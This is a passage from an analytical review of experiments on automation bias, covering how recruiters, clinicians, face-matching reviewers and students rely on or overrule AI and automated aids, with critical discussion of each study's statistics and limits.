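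Cymek and colleagues say the effect may be social loafing, in which people try less hard in a team than alone. They cite an earlier experiment in which people checked chemical products after another person. When the first person was nearly always right, the second checked less often over time and missed more defects. According to *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, other studies found no loafing after a moderately reliable partner, and a poor partner can make people try harder. The effect seems to depend on the partner's record, and a human with a very good record can have the same effect as a machine.

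### Recruiters with better and worse AI

If people relax when a machine has a good record, a more accurate machine could lead to worse decisions. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to test this. Each reviewed 44 applications for a software engineering job and judged the applicants only on mathematical ability. The applications used data from an international survey that had tested people's mathematics, so Dell'Acqua could compare the recruiters' judgments with real results. The recruiters had an incentive to choose well.

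At random, recruiters got recommendations from a perfect AI, a good one or a worse one, or got no AI at all. They knew which kind they had. Compared with recruiters who had the lower-quality AI, those with higher-quality AI:

- spent less time on each application;
- put in less effort, which Dell'Acqua could track through the information they uncovered;
- were more likely to select the AI's recommended candidate automatically;
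- judged the applicants less accurately.

More experienced recruiters drove these results. Recruiters with the worse AI also learned to work with it and improved as they went along.

This is good evidence that people adjust their effort to the quality of a machine, but not that they do worse with a machine than without one, because the comparison is between two machines. People sometimes blur this difference when they retell the result. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes a passage from Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence* in which recruiters with high-quality AI also did worse than those with "no AI at all". In the abstract of the original paper, Dell'Acqua claims only that they did worse than recruiters with lower-quality AI.

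Dell'Acqua expected this result because of a mathematical model in which the recruiter behaves quite sensibly. A candidate is either good or bad, and the AI gives a score *s* between 0 and 1. If a share *p* of all candidates are good, the chance that this one is good is

*P* = *s*^(*a* − 1) × *p* ÷ [*s*^(*a* − 1) × *p* + (1 − *s*)^(*a* − 1) × (1 − *p*)]

where *a* is the precision of the AI. When *a* is 1 the score carries no information, and as *a* grows *P* moves towards 0 or 1. The recruiter can always find the right answer by working at a cost *C*, measured against a value of 1 for a correct decision. She works only when *P* is between *C* and 1 − *C*, and otherwise follows the AI.

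For example, suppose half the candidates are good and *C* is 0.2. The model then gives these results:

| AI correct on its own | Candidates the recruiter studies herself | Final decisions that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (no information) | 100% | 0% |
| 65% | 90% | 1.4% |
| 82% | 39% | 4.3% |
| 97% | 6% | 1.2% |

An AI that is right 82 per cent of the time leads to more wrong decisions than one that is right 65 per cent of the time. The recruiter's choice is rational because she values the effort she saves more than the accuracy she loses, though her employer may disagree. Dell'Acqua acknowledges that assuming her effort always produces the right answer exaggerates the effect, but the conflict between her interests and her employer's remains if effort only makes her more accurate.

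### When silence is evidence

Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, argue that people can miss more unflagged problems without being complacent, because a missing alert is itself information. Their argument grew out of research on breast screening, where software marks suspicious areas on X-rays and a specialist decides whether to recall the woman for more tests.

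Suppose a specialist sees a faint mark and puts the chance of cancer at 10 per cent. The software flags 90 per cent of cancers and 20 per cent of harmless marks, but it hasn't flagged this one. The odds of cancer change as follows:

new odds = old odds × (1 − share of cancers flagged) ÷ (1 − share of harmless marks flagged)

The old odds were 1 to 9, and the multiplier is 0.1 ÷ 0.8, or one-eighth, so the new odds are 1 to 72, a chance of about 1.4 per cent. A careful specialist might recall a woman if the chance of cancer is 10 per cent but not if it is 1.4 per cent. If the mark turns out to be cancer, the specialist has missed something she would have caught without the software, although she looked closely and reasoned correctly.

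The specialist may also have to limit recalls, because a screening service can handle only so many. If the software leads her to recall ten more women, she may have to skip recalling ten others whose cases are doubtful but unflagged. The software could then help her catch more cancers overall while making her miss some she would have caught alone. Alberdi and colleagues call this a raised diagnostic threshold and count it as "normative reliance", meaning reliance that fits a rational way of deciding.

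A rational person may also search less when there is no alert, so the logs showing that medical students opened fewer references are not proof of complacency.

Alberdi and colleagues also describe how an aid can cause errors even when nobody relies on it. For example, examining false alarms leaves less time for the rest of the X-ray. If a correct marker sits among several obviously false ones, the specialist may dismiss the whole cluster. In their own research, faulty output from the software influenced even specialists who said they mistrusted it, which excessive trust in the machine does not easily explain.

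These explanations make different predictions about what researchers should find when an aid fails to flag a problem:

| What the person does | Time and looking | Obvious problems | Discriminability (*d′*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks less | Fall | She misses more | Falls |
| Looks as much but thinks less | Stay about the same | She misses some more | Falls |
| Takes the missing alert as evidence | Stay about the same | She still catches them | Stays about the same |

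The cockpit results are the hardest to explain by a raised threshold. A gauge in the red zone is a clear signal, and the students knew that the gauges were always right, so anyone who saw one had no reason to dismiss it because the aid gave no prompt. The students must have looked at the gauges less, or hardly taken in what they saw. They also believed that the aid missed about a fifth of events, so by their own estimate a missing prompt wasn't strong evidence that nothing was wrong. Calling this complacency would still require a benchmark for the right amount of checking, but since tracking didn't improve, it's difficult to see what the students gained by neglecting the gauges.

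The circuit boards are different because a student who finds a faint scratch that the robot hasn't marked may decide that it's harmless. Either this or inattention would explain why students uncovered the whole board, took their time and still reported fewer defects. The marks that students placed on undamaged parts could help to decide between the two explanations. If students had only raised their threshold for reporting a defect, they should also have placed fewer false marks, leaving *d′* about the same, whereas inattention should have lowered *d′*. Cymek and colleagues have made their data public, so other researchers could test this.

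The prescribing results probably involve both. A raised threshold alone can't explain why students opened so few references for the dangerous medicine, but it could explain why they caught fewer dangers from memory. A student might half remember that a drug is risky for people with kidney disease, see no warning and let it go. Without alerts, students left out 75 necessary medicines that had nothing to do with the planted errors or false alarms. They left out 54 when the alerts were incorrect and 40 when they were correct. A raised threshold would produce this pattern, but students who weren't thinking about unflagged medicines would also have fewer doubts about them, and some of the omissions were surely slips.

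Treating an alert as evidence is harder to justify when the student has better evidence on the screen. The researchers had told students to believe the drug reference if it disagreed with an alert, yet 46 per cent of those who opened the reference for the falsely flagged medicine left the medicine out. Some may have misread the page, and others may have been cautious because withholding a medicine from a fictional patient does no harm.

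## Experiments in which people review a machine's face match

At an airport e-gate, a traveller puts her passport on a scanner and a camera photographs her. Software turns the passport photo and the new photo into lists of numbers and reports a match if the lists are similar enough. An officer oversees the gates, partly to catch the software's mistakes. In several experiments, people do a simple version of the officer's job. They see two faces and the system's answer, "same" or "different", and then give the final answer.

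A person reviewing a machine's face match can make a mistake by accepting a wrong decision or by overruling a right one. Someone who assumes that the machine is right should often accept wrong decisions and rarely overrule right ones. In these experiments people made both kinds of mistake, and when the system was very accurate, they made more mistakes by overruling it than by agreeing with it.

Matching strangers' faces is harder than it looks. Carragher and Hancock (2022), in *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*, cite error rates of 10 to 20 per cent for good photographs and above 30 per cent for more realistic ones. In one earlier test, passport officers did no better on average than untrained people, and individual officers' scores ranged from 57 to 95 per cent.

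### Believing wrong verdicts and overruling right ones

Carragher and Hancock ran five online experiments with members of the British public. Participants first judged 84 pairs of faces on their own. Half the pairs showed the same person twice, and half showed two different people. When participants then judged another 84 pairs, some saw a verdict beginning "Computer says", while a control group saw that the computer was offline.

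The verdicts came from a real face recognition algorithm. It got all 168 pairs right, so the researchers reversed some of its verdicts. In most of the experiments, they chose the pairs that scored closest to the algorithm's threshold, where a real system is most likely to make mistakes. In four of the five experiments, they told people exactly how accurate the system was. They also asked people to correct any verdicts they thought were wrong.

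| System | Its own accuracy | People alone | People with the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave a verdict | 97.6% | 75.5% | 83.5% |
| Gave a verdict and a similarity score | 97.6% | 76.2% | 86.6% |
| Gave a verdict | 92.9% | 76.6% | 84.0% |
| Gave a verdict, accuracy not disclosed | 92.9% | 74.3% | 81.2% |
| Wrong only on pairs people find easy | 90.5% | 75.3% | 82.9% |
| Wrong only on pairs people find hard | 90.5% | 76.5% | 83.1% |
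| Poor system | 54.8% | 73.9% | 73.6% |
| Poor system, accuracy not disclosed | 54.8% | 76.0% | 75.0% |

The control groups' scores barely changed between the two halves, so the gains came from the system. But every group with a good system still scored at least seven points lower than the system alone.

Some of the shortfall occurred because people believed the machine's wrong verdicts. In the first experiment, a wrong verdict lowered people's accuracy by 5 percentage points when the faces matched and by 15 when they didn't. Relative to the control group, the drops were 10 and 12 points. So for every hundred people who saw a wrong verdict, about 11 made a mistake they would otherwise have avoided. This figure is rough because only four pairs in the test had wrong verdicts.

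People made more mistakes by rejecting the system's correct verdicts than by accepting its wrong ones. Those who used the system that was 97.6 per cent accurate made about 14 mistakes each in 84 pairs. The system was wrong on only two of those pairs, so at least 12 of the 14 mistakes came from rejecting a correct verdict. By this calculation, people rejected at least one correct verdict in seven, although they knew that the system was almost always right. When they overruled it, they were wrong at least 87 per cent of the time.

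This is good evidence against simple deference. A person who always assumed the machine was right would have scored 97.6 per cent. The participants kept judging for themselves, and they often preferred their own opinion when the machine's was better.

The instructions invited corrections, though, which may have encouraged participants to disagree with the computer. A volunteer paid £2.50 to match faces may also feel that copying the computer isn't doing the job, while an officer at the end of a long shift may feel differently. The experiments therefore show that people don't always defer to the computer, but not how much they would defer if nobody had asked them to look for mistakes.

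### Why people don't catch the obvious mistakes

People could make both kinds of mistake because they had little idea which verdicts were wrong. In their last experiment, Carragher and Hancock tried to make the wrong verdicts easier to spot. They gave one group a system that made mistakes only on pairs that at least 89 per cent of people had judged correctly on their own. They expected this group to beat the system by correcting those mistakes and accepting the other verdicts, which would have given a score of over 99 per cent.

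The group averaged 82.9 per cent, and its accuracy on the easy pairs fell when the system's verdict was wrong. The fall was smaller than on hard pairs, but few people should misjudge easy pairs after a proper look, so some of them may have been looking less carefully. However, the researchers scored only people's answers and didn't measure how carefully they looked. A person with a slight doubt might also reasonably defer to a system that is right nine times in ten.

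A face-matching system's real mistakes are more likely to fall on pairs that the reviewer also finds hard, particularly when the system wrongly rejects a true match. When two photographs showed the same person, the pairs that people found hard tended to be the ones where the algorithm's confidence was lowest (a correlation of 0.56). The relationship was weaker for photographs of different people (0.27).

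How many mistakes reviewers catch must also depend on which ones reach them. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) reports that people's ability to detect false matches depends on the algorithm and its security configuration. A stricter threshold would presumably let fewer false matches through, but those that remained would tend to be closer lookalikes. An organisation that improved its system could therefore find its staff catching a smaller share of the mistakes, even if they were as careful as before.

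The results with the poor system were more encouraging. It was right on only 54.8 per cent of pairs, yet people did about as well with it as without it, even when the researchers had told them just that it would be right on "most" trials. Carragher and Hancock suggest that people worked out roughly how good it was, although nobody told them which answers were correct.

People may still have followed some of the system's advice, though. As in the 2026 experiment on synthetic faces, copying poor advice barely lowers accuracy if people do it only when they would otherwise be guessing. The averages are also consistent with a drop in accuracy of about three points. But if people had copied this system on a third of the pairs regardless of what they saw, their accuracy would have fallen by six or seven points, which the results rule out.

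So people made more use of good systems than bad ones, but did not use the good ones well. Bartlett, Carragher and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task*, compared the same data with statistical models of how two decision makers can combine their judgements. The models ranged from efficient to very inefficient, and people's results were closest to those of the least efficient.

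### A system that made no mistakes

Half the pairs in these experiments showed two different people, but impostors at a real border are rare, and people tend to miss what they rarely see. *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier experiment without a computer system. Participants missed about a quarter of the mismatched pairs when mismatches made up half of all pairs, and nearly half of the mismatched pairs when they made up only a tenth.

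Mueller and colleagues therefore used 160 pairs of faces, of which only 16 were mismatches, and chose the faces to reflect London's ethnic mix. They also did not alter the algorithm's answers, which were correct for every pair. They truthfully told participants that the algorithm had been over 99.9 per cent accurate on earlier faces. The 110 participants, all Londoners, judged each pair first without help and then again with the system's output.

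Accuracy improved with the system's help, but none of the 110 people matched its perfect score. Every mistake they made with its help therefore came from overruling a correct answer.

The experiment also compared two ways of showing the system's result. One group saw only the verdict, while the other saw a similarity score from 0 to 1, with anything above 0.5 counting as a match. Both groups improved by about the same amount at telling matches from mismatches, but the verdict-only group leaned more towards answering "match", so it missed more mismatches. People who saw scores changed their confidence only slightly when a score was near the threshold, whereas people who saw only verdicts changed theirs by about the same amount for every pair, including those with scores near the threshold.

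Mueller and colleagues conclude that a verdict shown without a score can bias people, and they recommend always showing the score. The verdicts may not have caused the bias, though the advice may still be sound. Another 111 people, who had heard nothing about any system, judged the same faces and favoured "match" about as much as the verdict-only group did in its unaided answers. People may come to favour that answer on their own when nine pairs in ten really match. The scores seem to have reduced this bias, although the comparison is imperfect because the extra group had already seen every pair once.

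Leaning towards the common answer is also reasonable if all mistakes count equally, because it raises accuracy. It becomes a problem at a border, where letting an impostor through may do far more harm than delaying an honest traveller. Nothing in the experiment gave people a reason to weigh the two mistakes differently.

### People who trusted the system gained more from it

If people overrule a good system too often, those who trust it more should do better. Carragher and Hancock had asked some participants what they thought of the system but left the answers for later research. They and a colleague tested trust directly in a 2024 follow-up. In the follow-up, 160 Americans judged 40 pairs of faces alone, then 40 more with a simulated system that was right on 38. Before the second half, the researchers told the participants that the system was 95 per cent accurate and asked them whether they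 trusted it to help.

Average accuracy rose from 82 to 91 per cent, with larger gains among those who said yes:

| | Trusted the system (130 people) | Did not (30 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Median gain in accuracy | 10 points | 6.25 points |
| Correct on the system's error pairs, judging alone | 77.5% | 78.5% |
| Correct on those pairs after seeing the wrong verdict | 53% | 66.5% |

The more a person's trust in the system exceeded their confidence in themselves, the more of the possible improvement they achieved (a correlation of 0.32). The researchers measured trust before people used the system, so the improvement can't have caused the trust. But they didn't assign trust at random, and people who trust a face recognition system may differ from others in ways that also improve their results.

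People who trusted the system accepted 47 per cent of its wrong verdicts, compared with about 34 per cent for everyone else. They were still more accurate overall because the system gave 19 right verdicts for every wrong one.

The published averages also suggest that people can partly tell good advice from bad, a question the 2026 experiment left open because it had no reliable baseline. A right verdict corrected people about 61 per cent of the time when they would have been wrong alone, while a wrong verdict misled them about 29 per cent of the time when they would have been right alone. The two percentages would be the same for someone who copied verdicts blindly.

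So people were selective, although the second figure depends on just four pairs of faces. They may just have taken advice when they felt unsure, rather than spotting the bad verdicts.

Only eight of the 160 people accepted every one of the system's verdicts. The average person overruled between three and four, and about seven in ten of the overruled verdicts were correct. Before starting, people predicted on average that they would score 81.5 per cent with the system's help, even though they knew they could get 95 per cent by always agreeing with it. Fifteen people got every pair right, which shows that a person can improve on a good system, but most did not.

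### Why the same attitude can help or harm

In the 2026 experiment on real and synthetic faces, people with a better opinion of AI did worse when AI was advising them. In the follow-up on face matching, those who trusted the system more did better. These results are compatible because the aid was right half the time in the first experiment and 95 per cent of the time in the second.

Under the copying model, a person who is right 75 per cent of the time alone would score as follows:

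| Accuracy of the aid | She copies 20% of verdicts | She copies 60% of verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 60% |
| 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 95% | 79% | 87% |

She loses 10 points by copying more when the aid is no better than a coin toss, and gains 8 when it is very accurate. Copying more makes no difference when the aid is exactly as good as she is. So if a favourable attitude leads people to copy more, it can worsen their results in one experiment and improve them in another, even though people behave the same way in both.

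The example shows that the two results are compatible, but not that copying caused the 2026 result. Pearson and colleagues found no clear evidence that people with a more favorable view of AI followed the guidance more.

How often people should agree with the system also depends on their job. A shop assistant who uses the 95 per cent system to check identity cards should nearly always agree with it if only her accuracy matters. But an airport officer employed to catch the system's mistakes will catch none if she always agrees with it, even though doing so raises her accuracy from 75 to 95 per cent. A study that reports only how much people improved may make this officer look successful.

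General attitudes to AI may be a poor guide to how people treat a particular system. Mueller and colleagues asked the verdict-only group ten questions about trust in AI, adapted from research on its use by the police, and found no relationship between their answers and their accuracy with the system's help. Somebody can dislike police cameras and still think they recognise faces accurately. People's estimates of this system's accuracy did correlate with their aided accuracy (0.38). The group had only 56 people, so a weak relationship with general trust could have gone undetected, but the pattern fits the label experiments, in which people seemed to follow whichever adviser they thought more competent.

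None of these questions were about whether a face recognition system is free of human bias, so the gains among trusting people provide little evidence for or against the technological protection fallacy.

Time pressure can also make people rely more on a machine without changing their beliefs about machines. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (2025) reports that people's own accuracy can fall when they are rushed, and that a simulated system helped them most when they had the least time. They also tended to follow it when it was wrong, and still did worse than the system alone. Relying on it more was partly sensible, because rushing had made their own judgement less useful compared with the system's.

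An organisation can avoid much of this by not showing people the machine's answer before they judge, an arrangement that Howard and colleagues mention. Phillips and Jeckeln (2025), in *Unlocking the power of partnership*, found that combining human and machine answers helps more when the partners are closer in accuracy. Combining the machine with people selected for their potential to improve the result was more accurate than using the machine alone or combining it with everybody. Somebody still needs a way to step in when the machine makes an absurd mistake.

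### Match scores on a list of suspects

Reviewing the results of a police search is usually harder than reviewing a border check, because a candidate list contains several lookalikes and may not include the right person. Carragher and Hancock describe a 2015 experiment in which a commercial system supplied lists of eight faces. Students made mistakes on more than half of the lists, and so did passport officers who used such systems at work.

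Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, tested whether the scores on such a list sway people. They showed 149 members of the American public a surveillance image of a robber and three candidates whom a face recognition program had supposedly found. The candidates had "biometric confidence scores" of 98, 90 and 84, which were unrelated to their faces. People rated from 1 to 7 how much each candidate looked like the robber, then chose one candidate or "none of them".

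| Score shown | Average similarity rating | Share of identifications |
|---|---|---|
| 98 | 4.21 | 34.5% |
| 90 | 3.58 | 31.8% |
| 84 | 3.20 | 33.6% |

Candidates with higher scores received higher ratings, but people picked the three candidates about equally often. Stewart and Kukucka had predicted that people would most often pick the candidate with the highest score. The percentages cover the 110 people who picked somebody.

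The effect on ratings is weaker evidence than it seems, because the scores always came in the same order. The researchers shuffled the faces, but the first face shown always had a score of 98 and the last always had 84. People may have rated the first face more generously and become stricter as they went on. Showing the scores in a random order would have separated the effect of the score from the effect of the order.

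The result for identifications also rules out only a large effect of the score, not a moderate one, because with 110 people the true share for the top score could plausibly be as high as 43 per cent. Many participants may also have paid too little attention to notice the score, which would have kept them from deferring to it. Only 21 of the 149 made fewer than two errors on a six-item check of what they had seen.

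All the candidates were presumably innocent, so the 74 per cent who picked one made a mistake. That figure is alarming, but without the right person on the list, the study can't show whether scores would help people find him. In a good system the best candidate usually has the highest score, so a reviewer would often be right to give it some weight.

The same people also did a second search, in which each candidate came with a randomly assigned piece of personal information instead of a score. This time the information did affect their choices. Of the 84 people who identified someone, 51 per cent chose the man with previous convictions for similar crimes, 26 per cent the one who had been in prison at the time of the robbery, and 23 per cent the one who had served in the Coast Guard.

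This is close to Dror's original point about bias. A computer had supposedly produced the list, yet a suspect's criminal record still influenced whom people identified. The record also seems to have influenced them more than the computer's score did, the opposite of what one would expect from people in awe of technology. But the first search used White faces, the second used Black faces, and most participants were White. People generally find faces of another race harder to match, and they may rely more on other information when a comparison is hard, so the difference between the searches may have had little to do with whether the information came from a machine.

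## Experiments that change what people believe about the technology

People who trusted the face-matching system did better with it, but they already had that trust, so it may not be why they did better. A stronger test is to change the beliefs of a randomly chosen half of participants and see whether they check more or less than the other half. Researchers have tried this by praising a device that did nothing, warning people that AI makes mistakes, and letting people see an aid fail. Warnings helped in some experiments and did little in others. In the one direct comparison, people who had seen the aid fail did better than people who had only been told that it could.

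### A device that did nothing

For *The placebo effect of human augmentation* (2023), Villa, Kosch and colleagues fitted 30 people with a cap that records brain activity and told them it would sharpen their minds. An AI would supposedly read their brain waves and tune sounds that they couldn't consciously hear. The device played no sounds. The researchers could use data from 27 of the 30 people.

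Each person played a gambling game twice, once with the device supposedly on and once with it supposedly off. A round began with 27 cards, including one or three losing cards, face up for one second. The computer then turned them over and shuffled them too fast for anyone to follow. Players turned up cards one at a time and could stop whenever they liked. They earned 10 or 30 points for each winning card and lost 250 or 750 points for a losing card. Turning over more cards meant taking more risk.

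The story about the device clearly raised people's expectations. On average, they expected to score 480 points with it and 347 without it. But it had no clear effect on risk-taking. People turned over about 0.8 more cards with the device "on", from an average of 18 or 19 (95 per cent interval 0.4 fewer to 2 more). Villa and colleagues dismiss any difference as smaller than one card, but their statistical model codes "on" as 1 and "off" as −1, so their figure is half the difference.

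People who expected to gain more from the device took more risks when they thought it was on. A general liking for risk can't explain this result, because someone who likes risk would have gambled in both games. But the researchers didn't assign these expectations, and a pattern across 27 people can depend on two or three of them. The players who expected the most may also have been the most eager to give the researchers the result they seemed to want.

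Aalto University's press release, *Blind trust in enhancement technologies encourages risk-taking*, goes further, stating that most participants thought the device had helped them and that this made them take greater risks. Yet when people rated the statement that it had improved their performance, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), the average was 4.11, close to undecided. The paper treats 3 as the neutral point of this scale, although the midpoint is 4.

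Even a clear result would have been only loosely related to the technological protection fallacy. Players believed the device had improved their own abilities, and they had no answer from a machine to check. Turning over more cards also makes sense for someone who really can follow the shuffle.

Other sham experiments show how hard it can be to lower people's expectations of AI. Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022), in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, gave word puzzles to 369 people in one experiment and 100 in another. Believing that an AI was supporting them made people expect to do better, and the belief lasted beyond the task. Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance*, tried to produce the opposite belief by telling some of their 66 participants that an AI that adjusted the pace of a letter-recognition task had made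 earlier users worse at it and more stressed. These participants still expected to do better with the AI on, and so did people who read the same description in an online study of 95.

A warning may therefore leave behaviour unchanged because it failed to change the belief, in which case the experiment hasn't tested whether the belief matters. Kloft and colleagues also found that people seemed to take in information faster when they thought the AI was on, so they don't appear to have relaxed. But this AI was not meant to give them answers, so they had no work to hand over to it.

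### Warning people that the AI can be wrong

Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested warnings on people who could see a machine's answers. Participants played clinicians and sorted pictures of tissue by whether they had more dark or light cells. A simulated AI labelled the first 60 pictures "positive" or "negative", getting 50 right and ten wrong. The ten it got wrong all had the same 60 to 40 split of colours. The researchers then switched the AI off, and participants judged 25 more pictures alone.

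The table gives the share of mistakes on the kind of picture that the AI got wrong. The figures for the second experiment are averages of two subgroups.

| What people read | Mistakes with the AI on | Mistakes after it was off |
|---|---|---|
| **First experiment (175 students)** | | |
| The AI is wrong 20% of the time | 13% | 7% |
| The AI is correct 80% of the time | 20% | 13% |
| No figure | 29% | 19% |
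| **Second experiment (198 people online)** | | |
| General warning | 17% | 14% |
| No warning | 30% | 28% |
| **Third experiment (243 people online)** | | |
| General warning | 32% | 15% |
| No warning | 35% | 24% |
| General warning, but no AI at any point | 4% | 6% |

The first experiment doesn't establish Vicente and Matute's conclusion that stating the AI's error rate works better than stating its accuracy. The two groups differed by 7 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 12 either way by a rough calculation, and the paper's own test found no significant difference. The only significant difference was between the group told "20% wrong" and the group given no figure, and it appeared only in the later half of the AI's mistakes. What people read accounted for about 4 per cent of the variation in mistakes (partial η² = .043). Vicente and Matute cite earlier experiments by Kim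 and Song in which giving any figure, however worded, made people less willing to accept an AI's advice. That seems a better description of these results too.

The group that had read no accuracy figure followed the AI's mistakes most often, yet guessed afterwards that it had been wrong 22 per cent of the time, close to the true 17 per cent. The "80% correct" group guessed 35 per cent. People therefore don't seem to have followed the AI's mistakes simply because they underestimated its error rate, at least judging by their guesses at the end.

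In the second experiment, everyone read that AI recommendations "can help to reduce human error". One group also read that AI systems are not infallible and "can also be biased". This group made about 12 points fewer mistakes while the AI was on, though the effect was again small as a share of the variation (partial η² = .039). The other group read only the praise, which might have led them to follow the AI more and made the warning look more useful than it would have otherwise.

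The third experiment repeated the second and added people who worked without the AI. The warning now made a difference of only 3 points while the AI was on, which was not significant. The effect of group in the whole analysis was much larger (partial η² = .145), but nearly all of it came from having the AI, because both groups with the AI did far worse than the people without it.

Chance could easily explain the gap between the results of the second and third experiments, so they don't really conflict. Combined, they show that the warning reduced mistakes by about 9 points, with a margin of error of about 7. In the third experiment, the AI added 31 points to the mistakes of people who got no warning. The warning therefore prevented roughly a quarter or slightly more of the mistakes that the AI caused, though the true share could be anywhere from almost none to about half.

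The warning may not have changed what many people believed about the AI. After the third experiment, people rated their trust in medical AI from 1 to 9. The average was 6.2 for those given the AI and the warning, and 6.3 for those given the AI alone. If the two groups held similar beliefs, they should behave similarly even if beliefs affect behaviour, so the result is weak evidence against the idea that beliefs matter.

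Some of the mistakes continued after the researchers switched the AI off, so people had evidently learned its wrong rule for these pictures. Trust may have helped them learn it, but they were no longer deferring to the AI. Vicente and Matute argue that the warning protected people at this stage, because those who had read it did not differ significantly from people who had never used the AI. But the direct comparison between AI users with the warning (15 per cent) and without it (24 per cent) was not significant either.

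No group in these experiments heard only that the AI might be biased. Vicente and Matute describe a 2024 experiment by Gaba and colleagues that comes closer. People were less likely to trust a fair model when it came with a warning about bias. Beliefs about bias can evidently affect trust, but trusting a model less is different from checking its answers more carefully.

### Doctors who get wrong advice from a language model

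Doctors trained in AI should be less naive about it than members of the public. A trial by Qazi and colleagues, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors into the advice on three patients.

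| | Advice with no planted errors | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

About 70 per cent of the doctors in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. If the errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, the average loss in those cases was about 28 points.

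That is a large difference, but automation bias may not account for all of it, because the comparison group had good advice rather than none. Suppose a doctor would score 70 per cent on a case alone and 85 per cent with good advice. If she is given bad advice but recognises it and ignores it, she scores 70, and the trial records a loss of 15 points even though the AI hasn't misled her. A third group without ChatGPT would have shown how much of the difference came from losing good advice and how much from being misled by bad advice.

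The trial also can't show that training fails, since every doctor had taken the course and untrained doctors might have done even worse. A classroom exercise by Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, has the same problem. They gave 185 medical students a lecture on what AI can and can't do, then asked them to rank possible diagnoses before and after using a chatbot. Accuracy rose for 65 students and fell for 26. Both groups reported more influence from the AI than the other students reported, so they noticed that it had changed their answers but apparently not whether the change was an improvement.

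In a follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), 72 doctors with AI training received six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which was again wrong in three. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with an accuracy rating and a green, amber or red light for each piece of advice. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

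This trial is better evidence for giving people a second check than for correcting their beliefs. The ratings came from three other language models and could help a doctor identify which particular answer to doubt, which a general warning doesn't do. The trial gave the same doctors both the ratings and the benchmark figure, so it can't show how much the figure contributed. A doctor who rejects ChatGPT's answer because three other models gave it a red light may also trust technology as much as before.

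### Hearing about failures and seeing them

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) compared telling people about automation failures with letting them see some. Twenty-four engineering students, one of whom was later excluded, ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and suggested a repair. Students could check the aid by clicking to reveal tank levels, gas flows and other readings.

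The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. In training, it worked perfectly for half of them and missed two of ten faults for the rest. The experimenter gave feedback to make sure that the second group noticed the misses. In the later test, the aid handled the first nine faults correctly, missed the tenth and thirteenth, and misdiagnosed the fourteenth.

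| | Only heard about failures | Had also seen missed faults |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute before a fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first fault the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second fault the aid missed | 22% | 18% |

The percentages correspond to about eight of ten students against two of eleven for the first missed fault. With so few students, the exact size of the difference is uncertain, but it is hard to attribute to chance. The number of readings, a direct measure of vigilance, also rose. By the second missed fault the groups were alike, presumably because the other students had learned the same lesson from the first.

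About 74 per cent of the students followed the wrong diagnosis, and the rate was almost the same whether or not they had seen the aid miss alarms. Bahner and colleagues report that in their earlier experiment, students who had seen wrong diagnoses rather than missed alarms in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but they didn't check more while the aid was silent.

So the students seem to have learned which function of the aid was unreliable, not that machines in general are fallible. If they had been checking less because of a general faith in technology, one failure should have made them more suspicious of everything the aid did. The narrower response makes sense if people estimate how often each function fails, because a missed alarm would raise their estimate for alarms more than for diagnoses.

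The students who saw failures also had more exact information than those who only heard about them. They had watched the aid miss one fault in five, while the other group knew only that failures "might" occur. Students who had read that the aid misses one fault in five might have been just as watchful, but nobody in the experiment was told this. The advantage of seeing a failure may therefore come from its vividness or from learning the failure rate.

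Either would help explain why the medical students in the prescribing experiments checked so little after hearing that alerts were "occasionally" wrong. People can also overreact to errors they see, as they did when they abandoned a statistical model that still outperformed them. Seeing an error helps only if people recognise it as one. Vicente and Matute's participants got no feedback while the AI was on, and in the first experiment those given no figure followed its mistakes more often as they went along.

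People might come to trust a system more after a run of successes. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI. The first ten were all correct, to establish its credibility. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82 per cent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46 per cent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80 and 20 per cent. No group started with wrong suggestions, so the experiment can't show how much the initial run of correct ones contributed to this drop in accuracy.

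### What else keeps people following bad advice

Newer experiments suggest that *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* goes a little too far if its conclusion about training and instructions is that they have no effect. Beliefs about how often a machine fails probably explain some over-reliance, because changing what people know about its failures sometimes changes what they do. But people who had heard about the risk still over-relied a good deal, and three other causes could explain much of that.

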